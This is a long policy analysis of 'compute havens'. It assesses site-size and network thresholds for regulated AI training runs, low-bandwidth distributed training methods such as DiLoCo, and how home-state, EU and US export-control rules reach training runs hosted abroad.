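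By the end of the period, 71 countries had a law at or above level 4, the level of the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR. Countries adopted these laws in different years, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta could compare each country's openings before and after adoption with those in countries that had not yet adopted such a law or never did. Openings in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible.

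| Group of countries | Extra openings a year | Change | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | +21% | none |
| More consumer-facing industry | 1.3 | +33% | 5% level |
| Less consumer-facing industry | 0.1 | close to zero | none |
| Richer | 1.0 | +22% | 10% level |
| Poorer | 0.0 | close to zero | none |

Stricter laws were followed by more data centres, at least in countries with many shops, banks and other businesses that handle customers' data. This is because a bank that can't send its records abroad, for example, must have them processed at home. The increase was larger where electricity was cheap, so price had some influence on how countries responded to the laws.

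The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. When researchers test several groups, one may look significant by chance, and after a correction for this, the results for the consumer-facing and richer groups are no longer statistically significant. Both become significant again if the researchers cap the most extreme values. The database also covers large listed companies better than small or state-owned sites.

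A data-transfer law requires work to stay in the country, but a law that makes developers report large training runs adds a burden they can avoid by leaving. The study has no case of the second kind, so it does not show that strict AI laws will attract training runs.

Its test on cryptocurrency mining may be closer to AI training. Mining sites handle no personal data, and the test found no effect of the laws on their openings. Training data usually contain some personal information, but a developer does not have to move customers' records back and forth every day as a bank does. Data-transfer laws therefore probably have little influence on where training takes place.

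Kässi and Lehdonvirta also found no sign that a stricter law in one country shifted data centres to or from its neighbours. They did not test for moves to distant countries, which they think unlikely because data centres need to be near their users. That reason does not apply to training, because no user waits for a reply while a model trains. Cloud experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers elsewhere could usually send their training work to American cloud regions without much loss of performance, which helped the United States keep its early lead.

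### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Training has moved abroad in at least one case. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, the work had been shifting since April 2025, when the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China.

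The Chinese companies rent computing from non-Chinese operators, which own the Nvidia chips and run the data centres. This arrangement complied with the American export rules of the time. An earlier American rule would have treated such leasing as a violation, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took full effect.

Access to chips seems to have driven this move. The sources do not mention electricity prices, and Singapore would be an odd choice for cheap power. DeepSeek, which works under the same Chinese laws and could buy the same electricity, had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and kept its training in China. This is what one would expect if chips were the reason, though it is only one company and the sources are anonymous. Alibaba and ByteDance also stayed closer to home where they could, with Chinese companies increasingly running their finished models on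 domestic chips.

This case is the most relevant to compute havens because the companies were training AI on a large scale. But they wanted better hardware, and nothing in the report suggests they were trying to escape supervision of their models. They also went to countries that already had working data centres with Nvidia chips. A developer in a hurry to avoid a new AI law would presumably do the same, which favours Malaysia over a country that has hydropower but is still building its data centres.

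Chips have become harder to get since then. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, describes chip production as "a binding constraint on the pace of the AI compute buildout". A seller with more orders than chips has little reason to risk supplying an unknown buyer in a country that has never hosted such chips.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

The obvious precedent for moving computing to escape regulation is 2021, when Bitcoin miners left China. Miners use specialised machines to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. In May and June of that year, Chinese authorities began closing mines across the country.

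The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked the result by estimating each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of miners in certain pools (groups that combine their machines and divide the rewards). China's share of the world's mining fell from about 46% in April 2021 to zero, on paper, in July and August. Over the same months, the American share rose from about 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%.

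Most of the early change in those figures comes from China's share dropping out of the total, although people often cite them as proof of a rapid migration. Removing China's 46% raises the American share from 17% to 17/54, or 31%, and Kazakhstan's to 15%, even if no machines move. Only the last few percentage points of the increase need another explanation. The real growth came later, and by January 2022 total mining had recovered to about its level before the ban, with the United States accounting for 38% of it.

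Cambridge's next update also showed China back at about a fifth of the world's mining in September 2021. Some miners there had probably kept operating through the crackdown and hidden their addresses. An overseer relying on the summer's figures would have wrongly concluded that China, the world's second-largest mining country, had no mines.

Regulation pushed cryptocurrency miners out of China, and cheap power then influenced where they went. Access to chips did not restrict them, because they owned their machines and could ship them abroad. AI developers generally need an export licence to ship advanced chips to a new country, which is the main reason the miners' case carries over poorly to AI.

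Electricity is a cryptocurrency miner's largest running cost, but only about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre. Miners can work in sheds with fans and a modest internet connection, and can switch off when the grid is short of power. A large training run needs dense racks, heavy cooling and fast links between thousands of chips. Kazakhstan attracted miners with cheap coal power, then restricted them within months when electricity ran short. A similar restriction would be more serious for an AI company with a few billion dollars of chips on the site.

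Mining sites still matter to the ranking because they have grid connections and transformers that an AI company would otherwise wait years for. The ranking should count them as convertible sites, each with a time to power, rather than as existing AI capacity.

### How large a site has to be

The 100 MW gate in the example of Aldia and Borva was only an illustration. A better threshold starts from the training run that overseers worry about. California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that is a reasonable definition of a large run. The time that a site needs for it is:

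training time = 10^26 / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that. At one kilowatt per chip, a 25 MW site holds 25,000 chips:

10^26 / (25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

| IT capacity | H100s at 1 kW each | Days for 10^26 operations | Operations in six months |
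|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 MW | 2,500 | 1,157 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 289 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 25 MW | 25,000 | 116 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 29 | 6 × 10^26 |

A 100 MW minimum would therefore exclude countries where a developer could finish a regulated training run in two or three months. To qualify for this ranking, a country should have at least one operational site that is equipped for AI chips and has at least 25 MW of IT capacity. Access to the chips is a separate requirement. A site under construction does not qualify, but the ranking should record when it is due to open. The ranking should ignore announced sites until construction begins.

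A much lower threshold would exclude few countries. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which a 2.5 MW site could perform in about four months. Any country with one modern server hall might qualify, so the list would be too long to help decide where to look.

The 25 MW figure assumes that one customer has the whole site. Many sites have several tenants, so some countries will pass even though no developer could rent enough chips there. It is better to include too many countries than too few, since an overseer loses little by checking an extra one. The threshold also depends on the hardware. At 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the average for chips in use at the start of this year, 25 MW is enough to finish the run in less than three months. Huawei's chips need about twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for each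 calculation, so a site using them would have to be considerably larger.

A country with a 25 MW site could host a training run that California's law covers, but not one that would produce a model able to compete with the newest ones. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in operation, had about 946 MW in September, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, roughly what 65 MW of the same chips would provide. The ranking should therefore separately mark countries with a site of 100 MW or more.

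Both figures will need regular revision. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of that growth comes from more efficient chips, so the megawatts needed for 10^26 operations will keep falling, while the most advanced training runs get larger.

Some countries have no single 25 MW site but several smaller ones. Two 15 MW sites could together meet the 25 MW threshold only if the network between them is good enough to train one model across both.

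## How good a network connection a split training run needs

Two sites training one model together must keep their copies of it synchronized. The amount of network traffic this takes depends mostly on the training method.

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, in small steps. At each step the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, which is the direction to move each parameter so that the model predicts the text better. In the usual method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the groups average their gradients before any of them takes the next step. The gradient has one value per parameter, so at every step each group sends roughly as much data as the whole model contains, and the chips may sit idle until the average comes back.

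Inside a data centre, very fast cables keep that wait short. Over ordinary internet connections, the wait makes training impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years if each participant had a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

### Averaging less often

The way round this is to exchange updates less often. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, every site starts from the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for H steps. Each site then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average the results:

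average change = (1/M) × sum over the M sites of (starting parameters − new parameters)

They apply this average to the shared copy, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from there. The traffic falls by a factor of H.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this at Google DeepMind with eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps (H = 500). The main model was tiny, with 150 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same time, computing and data. Ordinary training with eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

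DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst while the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), the sites exchange a few layers at a time, continue training while the data travel, and round each value they send to four bits. With a model of one billion parameters and two groups of chips, this cut the data exchanged by a factor of 400 and left the quality about the same. For the shortest run, the paper estimates that ordinary training over a 1 Gbit/s link would take 109 hours instead of 40 minutes, while the streaming version would take 53 minutes.

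They also simulated larger models. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needed links of 100 to 300 Gbit/s between sites, while the streaming method needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s, even for a model of 100 billion parameters. The requirement stays roughly flat because computation grows faster than traffic as models get larger, leaving more time to send each update. The simulation ignores delays inside each data centre, so real runs could do somewhat worse.

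The second change, training while the data travel, can fail when used alone. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training a model of 1.5 billion parameters this way broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. This is probably because the overlap is stable only when the sites exchange the model piece by piece.

### Larger models and real distances

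In both versions of DiLoCo, a slow or broken site holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this constraint. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to pieces from sites that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. A site that drops out can rejoin later with an up-to-date copy of the model.

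In one set of experiments, training models of up to 9 billion parameters with eight groups of chips took about a hundredth of the bandwidth that data parallelism needs. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 with ordinary training. With sixteen groups, a smaller model's text score held steady but its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Acker and colleagues had earlier found that their own variant of DiLoCo produced a worse model than ordinary training, so the results may depend a good deal on who sets the method up.

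Google DeepMind (2026) also used the decoupled method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This is the best evidence that the simulated bandwidth figures hold in practice, because the sites were actually far apart.

The largest model here, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone with enough chips could join the project over the internet, and participants were rewarded for the computing they contributed. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, at two bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made each exchange about 146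 times smaller than a full 32-bit update. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates.

Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, which seem too low. By their compression figures, each participant had to send nearly 16 gigabits per round. That would take 143 seconds at 110 Mbit/s, and downloading everyone else's updates at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes. If the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, the download would take a little over a minute, which fits the reported time. It is safer to assume the run needed around 4 Gbit/s per participant, which is in the same range as the Google experiments.

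| Method | Largest model | Groups of chips | Reduction in traffic | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 0.4 billion parameters | usually 8 | 500 times | slightly better for the same time and computing |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 billion | 2 | 400 times | about equal |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 2 to 16 | about 100 times | about equal with 8 groups, slightly worse with 16 |
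| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 | about 4,400 times | no controlled comparison |

The last entry, Covenant-72B, matters because it is the only model in the table of a commercially familiar size. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, against 84.3 for Llama 2. These scores show that the method works, but not how much it reduces quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models used different data and training recipes.

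### The distance to the frontier

None of these runs comes near the size that worries regulators. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/200 of the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law. In December, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used for models like xAI's Grok 4, and companies have released several generations of models since then.

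Epoch AI finds that the computing used in split training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about 5-fold for the most advanced models, so the gap between them is closing quite fast. It expects the main obstacle to be collecting enough chips from scattered contributors, and considers bandwidth unlikely to be the limit soon. That obstacle applies less to a country with two or three proper data centres, which already has the chips and needs only to connect them.

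Splitting a run across a few sites is also technically easier than splitting it across many. Epoch AI calculates from earlier scaling experiments that a run across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run at one site to reach the same quality. If each doubling of the number of sites raises the computing needed by the same proportion, two sites need about 15% more than one. Two 15 MW sites would then do the work of a single site of about 26 MW, which just passes the 25 MW threshold. The Decoupled DiLoCo results suggest that the extra computing needed could be less, though those models were far smaller than any the threshold is meant to cover.

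Some later stages of training are even easier to split. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Producing the attempts takes most of the work, and the chips doing it can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model.

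### A 200 GB example

A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits per parameter, takes up 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending one copy takes 160 seconds at 10 Gbit/s and 16 seconds at 100 Gbit/s.

Suppose two sites train this model together and each step takes 10 seconds of computing. Both send their updates at the same time, and training stops until the updates arrive. The table gives the share of time the chips spend waiting.

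| Link between the sites | Time to send 200 GB | Exchange at every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 99% | 62% | 29% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 94% | 14% | 4% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 16 seconds | 62% | 2% | under 1% |

With ordinary training, the chips sit idle most of the time even at 100 Gbit/s. If the sites exchange four-bit values every 100 steps, 10 Gbit/s is plenty. If they also keep training while the data travel, they can spread the traffic evenly, at an average of 0.4 Gbit/s in each direction.

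A run of 10^26 operations would train a larger model, with about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Two 15 MW sites would need about 110 days to finish it. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek used for its V3 model, each step would take around 33 seconds. If the sites exchanged four bits per parameter once every 100 steps, the traffic would average about 1.1 Gbit/s, which is more than the smaller model needs but well within the capacity of a 10 Gbit/s link.

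Suppose a small country's international links can carry 100 Gbit/s in total. Sending a single 16-bit copy of the smaller model as fast as possible would fill all of them for 16 seconds, and the country's internet users would notice. A steady stream of 1.1 Gbit/s would take up about 1% of the capacity. If both sites are in the same country, the traffic between them need not use the international links.

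### Linking ten gigawatts

The requirements are very different for a company that wants to split a very large run without changing the training method. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published last October, analyses a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange full gradients after every batch.

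Each batch takes about five seconds to process, so Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre, so crossing the whole network takes 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

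Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A rich country with open land between its sites could build it. Each link across an ocean would need 30 cables like MAREA, so splitting such a run between continents is not feasible for now. Epoch AI expects that even in the United States, companies will prefer single large sites until they run out of places with enough power.

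### What cable maps and bandwidth statistics measure

TeleGeography, a market-research firm, publishes the best-known map of undersea cables. It shows existing and planned cables, their owners and their landing points, where they come ashore. The map is useful for counting a country's routes to the outside world, although two cables that land on the same beach can fail together. It is much less useful for judging how much bandwidth a data centre could rent, because a line on the map could be an old cable that is nearly full or a new one with most of its fibres unused.

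The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, collects national figures for international bandwidth. It distinguishes lit capacity (what the installed equipment can carry) from the capacity in use. Cable owners also quote design capacity (what a cable could carry with all its equipment installed). MAREA's 200 Tbit/s figure covers the whole cable system and does not show how much any one country uses.

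A country's usage can be low because it has few internet users, or because streaming companies keep copies of popular films on local servers. Neither prevents a data centre from leasing 10 Gbit/s. Per-user bandwidth statistics are even less suitable, since a training run needs the same bandwidth however many people live in the country. The ranking should use the capacity that an operator can lease at the site, and treat the national totals as a rough check.

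A landlocked country's traffic crosses a neighbour by land to reach an undersea cable, so the neighbour's network operators influence the price and its government can interrupt the service. Paraguay depends on Brazil and Argentina in this way, and Kazakhstan depends largely on Russia. Iceland has its own landing points but only a few cables. For a run in one building, an interruption delays the delivery of data or the finished model, but training can continue. An interruption would disrupt a run split across the border more. The failure tests for Decoupled DiLoCo simulated broken chips, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a site loses its connection for a week.

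Latency, the time a signal takes to arrive, matters more for serving users than for training. A data centre 10,000 km from its users adds at least 100 milliseconds to every exchange with them. People notice this in a voice conversation, and it adds up when a program sends hundreds of short requests one after another. In a training run that exchanges updates about every 15 minutes, the same delay is about 0.01% of the time between updates. Streaming DiLoCo can tolerate a delay as long as a full training step, which is several seconds for a large model.

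### A gate or a weight

The ranking should not require direct access to subsea cables. That would exclude every landlocked country, although a neighbour's cables can easily supply the few gigabits per second that these methods need. A run in one building needs even less. If a token is about four bytes of text, 18 trillion tokens come to 72 TB, which takes about 16 hours to download at 10 Gbit/s.

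A better pass/fail test is whether the site itself can lease a 10 Gbit/s connection. Almost every data centre that meets the 25 MW threshold will pass, since few customers would rent one without such a connection, but the test excludes the occasional remote dam or mine with plenty of power and no fibre. The number of independent routes out of the country can have a small weight, perhaps 5% of the total score, because it affects the risk of interruptions more than whether a run is possible.

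The ranking can count the combined IT capacity of up to eight small AI-equipped sites in a country if links of at least 10 Gbit/s connect them. It should mark any country that passes only by combining sites as provisional, because even Covenant-72B, the largest of the low-bandwidth runs described above, used less than 1% of 10^26 operations.

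## Which laws reach a training run abroad

A country with everything a large training run needs may still not be a compute haven, because other governments can sometimes apply their own rules to the developer. Four kinds of law can apply to the same run: the laws of the country where the data centre is located, those of the developer's home country, those of the market where the developer sells the model, and export controls on the chips.

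Only the host government can send inspectors into the data centre or cut off its power. Other governments with ties to the training run have to threaten to withhold something that the developer or the data centre's owner wants, such as access to European customers or next year's chips.

### The host country's law

Host governments control data centres mostly through laws that are not specific to AI, such as planning rules, customs law and the terms of a grid connection. An AI statute adds to this control only if it requires someone to report a large training run or lets officials inspect one, and few statutes do either.

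Even the European Union's AI Act gives developers little reason to train in one country rather than another. It does not make data-centre operators report training runs, and its rules for large models depend on where the model is sold. A developer who sells a model only in Brazil therefore has no more duties under those rules if it trains the model in Germany than if it trains it in Paraguay. For the same reason, the Act's adoption in Norway and Iceland will matter less to a ranking of hosts than it might seem.

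### The developer's home state

The United States is the home state of most of the largest developers, and it has no federal law on large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closest. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the order as requiring developers to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the main duties now come from individual US states.

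California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect this January. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Stricter duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

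The definition doesn't depend on where the computers are, so a Californian company that trains in Kazakhstan has the same duties as one that trains in Fresno. Read literally, it also covers a developer in Seoul with no office in California. But the state's attorney general would have to sue that developer in a court with jurisdiction over it, which usually requires the developer to do some business in California.

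Under SB 53, California learns little about training runs. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They do not have to announce a run before it starts or say where it will take place. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of the cost of renting the chips at a 100 MW site for six months.

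New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses roughly the same thresholds as California's law, but it allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a model trained abroad falls outside it until it has some connection with the state.

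Both laws mainly bind large American companies that overseers already know about. A new company from a country without an AI law may have no legal duties at home. Congress could still change the American companies' obligations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict than its own rules.

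### The market where the model is sold

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, the rules on general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, even if the provider is established elsewhere. The provider is usually the developer. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, and a free model can count.

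Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This is the total for all of training. Bernabei and colleagues mistakenly describe it as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

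The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers budget their computing in advance, so the notice can be due well before training ends. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, whom the Commission can contact.

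These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model (with access to the source code if necessary) and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

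The Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply if the developer never places the model on the EU market. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, also exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes models for purely military purposes and those made solely for scientific research.

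The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their AI system's output, according to *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An AI system is the finished application, and the model is a component inside it. A company abroad that uses its own model to screen job applicants for a French employer could therefore have to follow the rules for high-risk systems once they take effect, but that would not oblige it to evaluate the underlying model for systemic risk.

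The Act therefore gives a company a strong reason to comply if it wants European customers, and hardly any if it doesn't. It also tends to apply late, because a developer can train a model abroad, use it internally for a year and then decide whether to sell it in Europe. That delay may be acceptable if overseers fear harm from public use, but the Act does not help if thieves copy the model before its release or the developer uses it dangerously in private.

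### Control over the chips

The United States controls chips even when another country makes them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an advanced chip subject to American export rules stays subject to them after a foreign company builds it into a server. Chips that Nvidia designs and has made in Taiwan are the main example. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants export licences within the US Commerce Department, can therefore set conditions for data centres that have never dealt directly with an American company.

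The current rules took effect on 19 November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing plan that the bureau never enforced. Chips can now require a licence because of the country they are going to or who will use them.

| Destination | Licence needed because of the destination? |
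|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and other countries under an American arms embargo | Yes |
| Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Saudi Arabia | Yes, under older lists of countries of concern |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for deals among pre-approved companies |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
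| Paraguay, Iceland, Norway, Ethiopia | No |

The five countries in the row for Malaysia and its neighbours are new additions. The bureau considers the risk too high that chips sent there will end up with prohibited buyers. It does not list the UAE among the additions, but a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), describes the UAE licence requirement and exception shown in the table.

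The last row matters most for this ranking. Several countries known for cheap hydropower face no general requirement for an American licence, so they pass the chip-supply gate more easily than Kazakhstan or Malaysia. They still have to find a seller, and the rule gives Nvidia another reason to be wary of unknown buyers.

### Who uses the chips

A supplier also needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if it knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100, which performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit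 numbers, the calculation is:

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about the same figure, 750. At one kilowatt each, 750 H100s need about 0.75 MW, or 3% of this ranking's 25 MW threshold. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese developer therefore cannot rent enough American-controlled chips at one foreign site for a regulated training run unless someone obtains a licence.

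Using several small sites together would not avoid the limit either, because it applies to the total across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital, and a split training run probably fits this description because its sites train one model together. There is some doubt because the sites exchange updates only occasionally and may otherwise run separately. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January, and it could remove the doubt by naming this kind of training in the final rule.

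The restriction covers the way Alibaba and ByteDance rented chips in Southeast Asia, which many companies believed was legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how the region's chip imports rose as China's access shrank, and notes that the bureau now says its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023. The bureau's claim covers cases in which a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

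None of this depends on what the developer trains or how safely. A company from Paraguay or France could rent 25,000 H100s in Paraguay for a reckless project without needing a licence under the rule, as long as no company from the restricted countries was behind it. The table below applies the three outside ties to different developers at the same site in Paraguay.

| Developer | Home-state law | EU AI Act | American chip controls |
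|---|---|---|---|
| Large Californian company that sells its model in Europe | SB 53 | Applies | Ownership checks, no licence |
| The same company, with a model for purely internal use | SB 53, mainly risk summaries and incident reports | Model duties do not apply | Ownership checks, no licence |
| New company from a country without an AI law, with no European sales | None | Model duties do not apply | Ownership checks, no licence |
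| Chinese company that rents more than about 750 H100s | Chinese law | Applies if it sells the model in Europe | Licence needed |

In the third row, only Paraguay's government could oversee the run. The host country matters most for developers like this one, which overseers are also least likely to have heard of.

### What a licence requires

The bureau decides applications case by case. For the five countries it has just added, it considers American security interests, how well the country's own export controls work, and whether its officials cooperate with American enforcement. Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients must report monthly what they shipped, how much and to whom. The restriction on remote customers has no such exemption, so it also applies to American-run data centres abroad.

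The conditions still apply after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later starts providing more than the permitted amount of computing to a restricted company, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, which needs its own licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them. Data centres that already had such customers when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence.

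Suppliers must also be able to show how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide this information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This is close to the system Heim and colleagues proposed, but the bureau wants the records only to find owners in restricted countries. An agency that oversees training runs would also need to know the size of each customer's run.

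In the rule, the bureau also warns host governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status under American export law. The policy currently covers only that evasion. If the bureau extended it to unsafe training, a small country would have a strong reason to watch what its data-centre tenants do.

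The bureau may not have the authority to do all this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but has not become law. A data-centre operator could argue in court that the bureau has now taken that power without authorization from Congress.

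### Bills on location and remote access

Congress may soon provide the missing authority. Three chip bills were not yet law in early December, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add them to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely accessing chips in overseas data centres, which The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes to the White House. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines and has little bearing on where training happens.

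The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad or keeping stock of them. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supports the Act, arguing that nobody knows where exported chips end up. She favours a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but the chip can't appear closer.

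Eastland reports that Nvidia will now require its smaller foreign cloud customers to use software that can locate its processors for US government audits. Nvidia used to object that tracking was untested.

Tracking chips would make it harder to smuggle them out of Malaysia. It would do much less about compute havens, where the chips may be in their declared location. A location check on a data centre in Ethiopia would confirm that the chips are there, but it would not identify the tenant or what the tenant is training.

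### Whether anyone checks the conditions

Conditions do not help much if nobody checks them, and Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling into China imply that checks have failed on a large scale. In March, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case gave the chip security bill new urgency.

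The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is more worrying because officials did investigate it. Commerce Department agents spent months looking into suspected smuggling, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite The New York Times. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts American supplies to the companies it names, until 23 November this year, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had put the company in the news.

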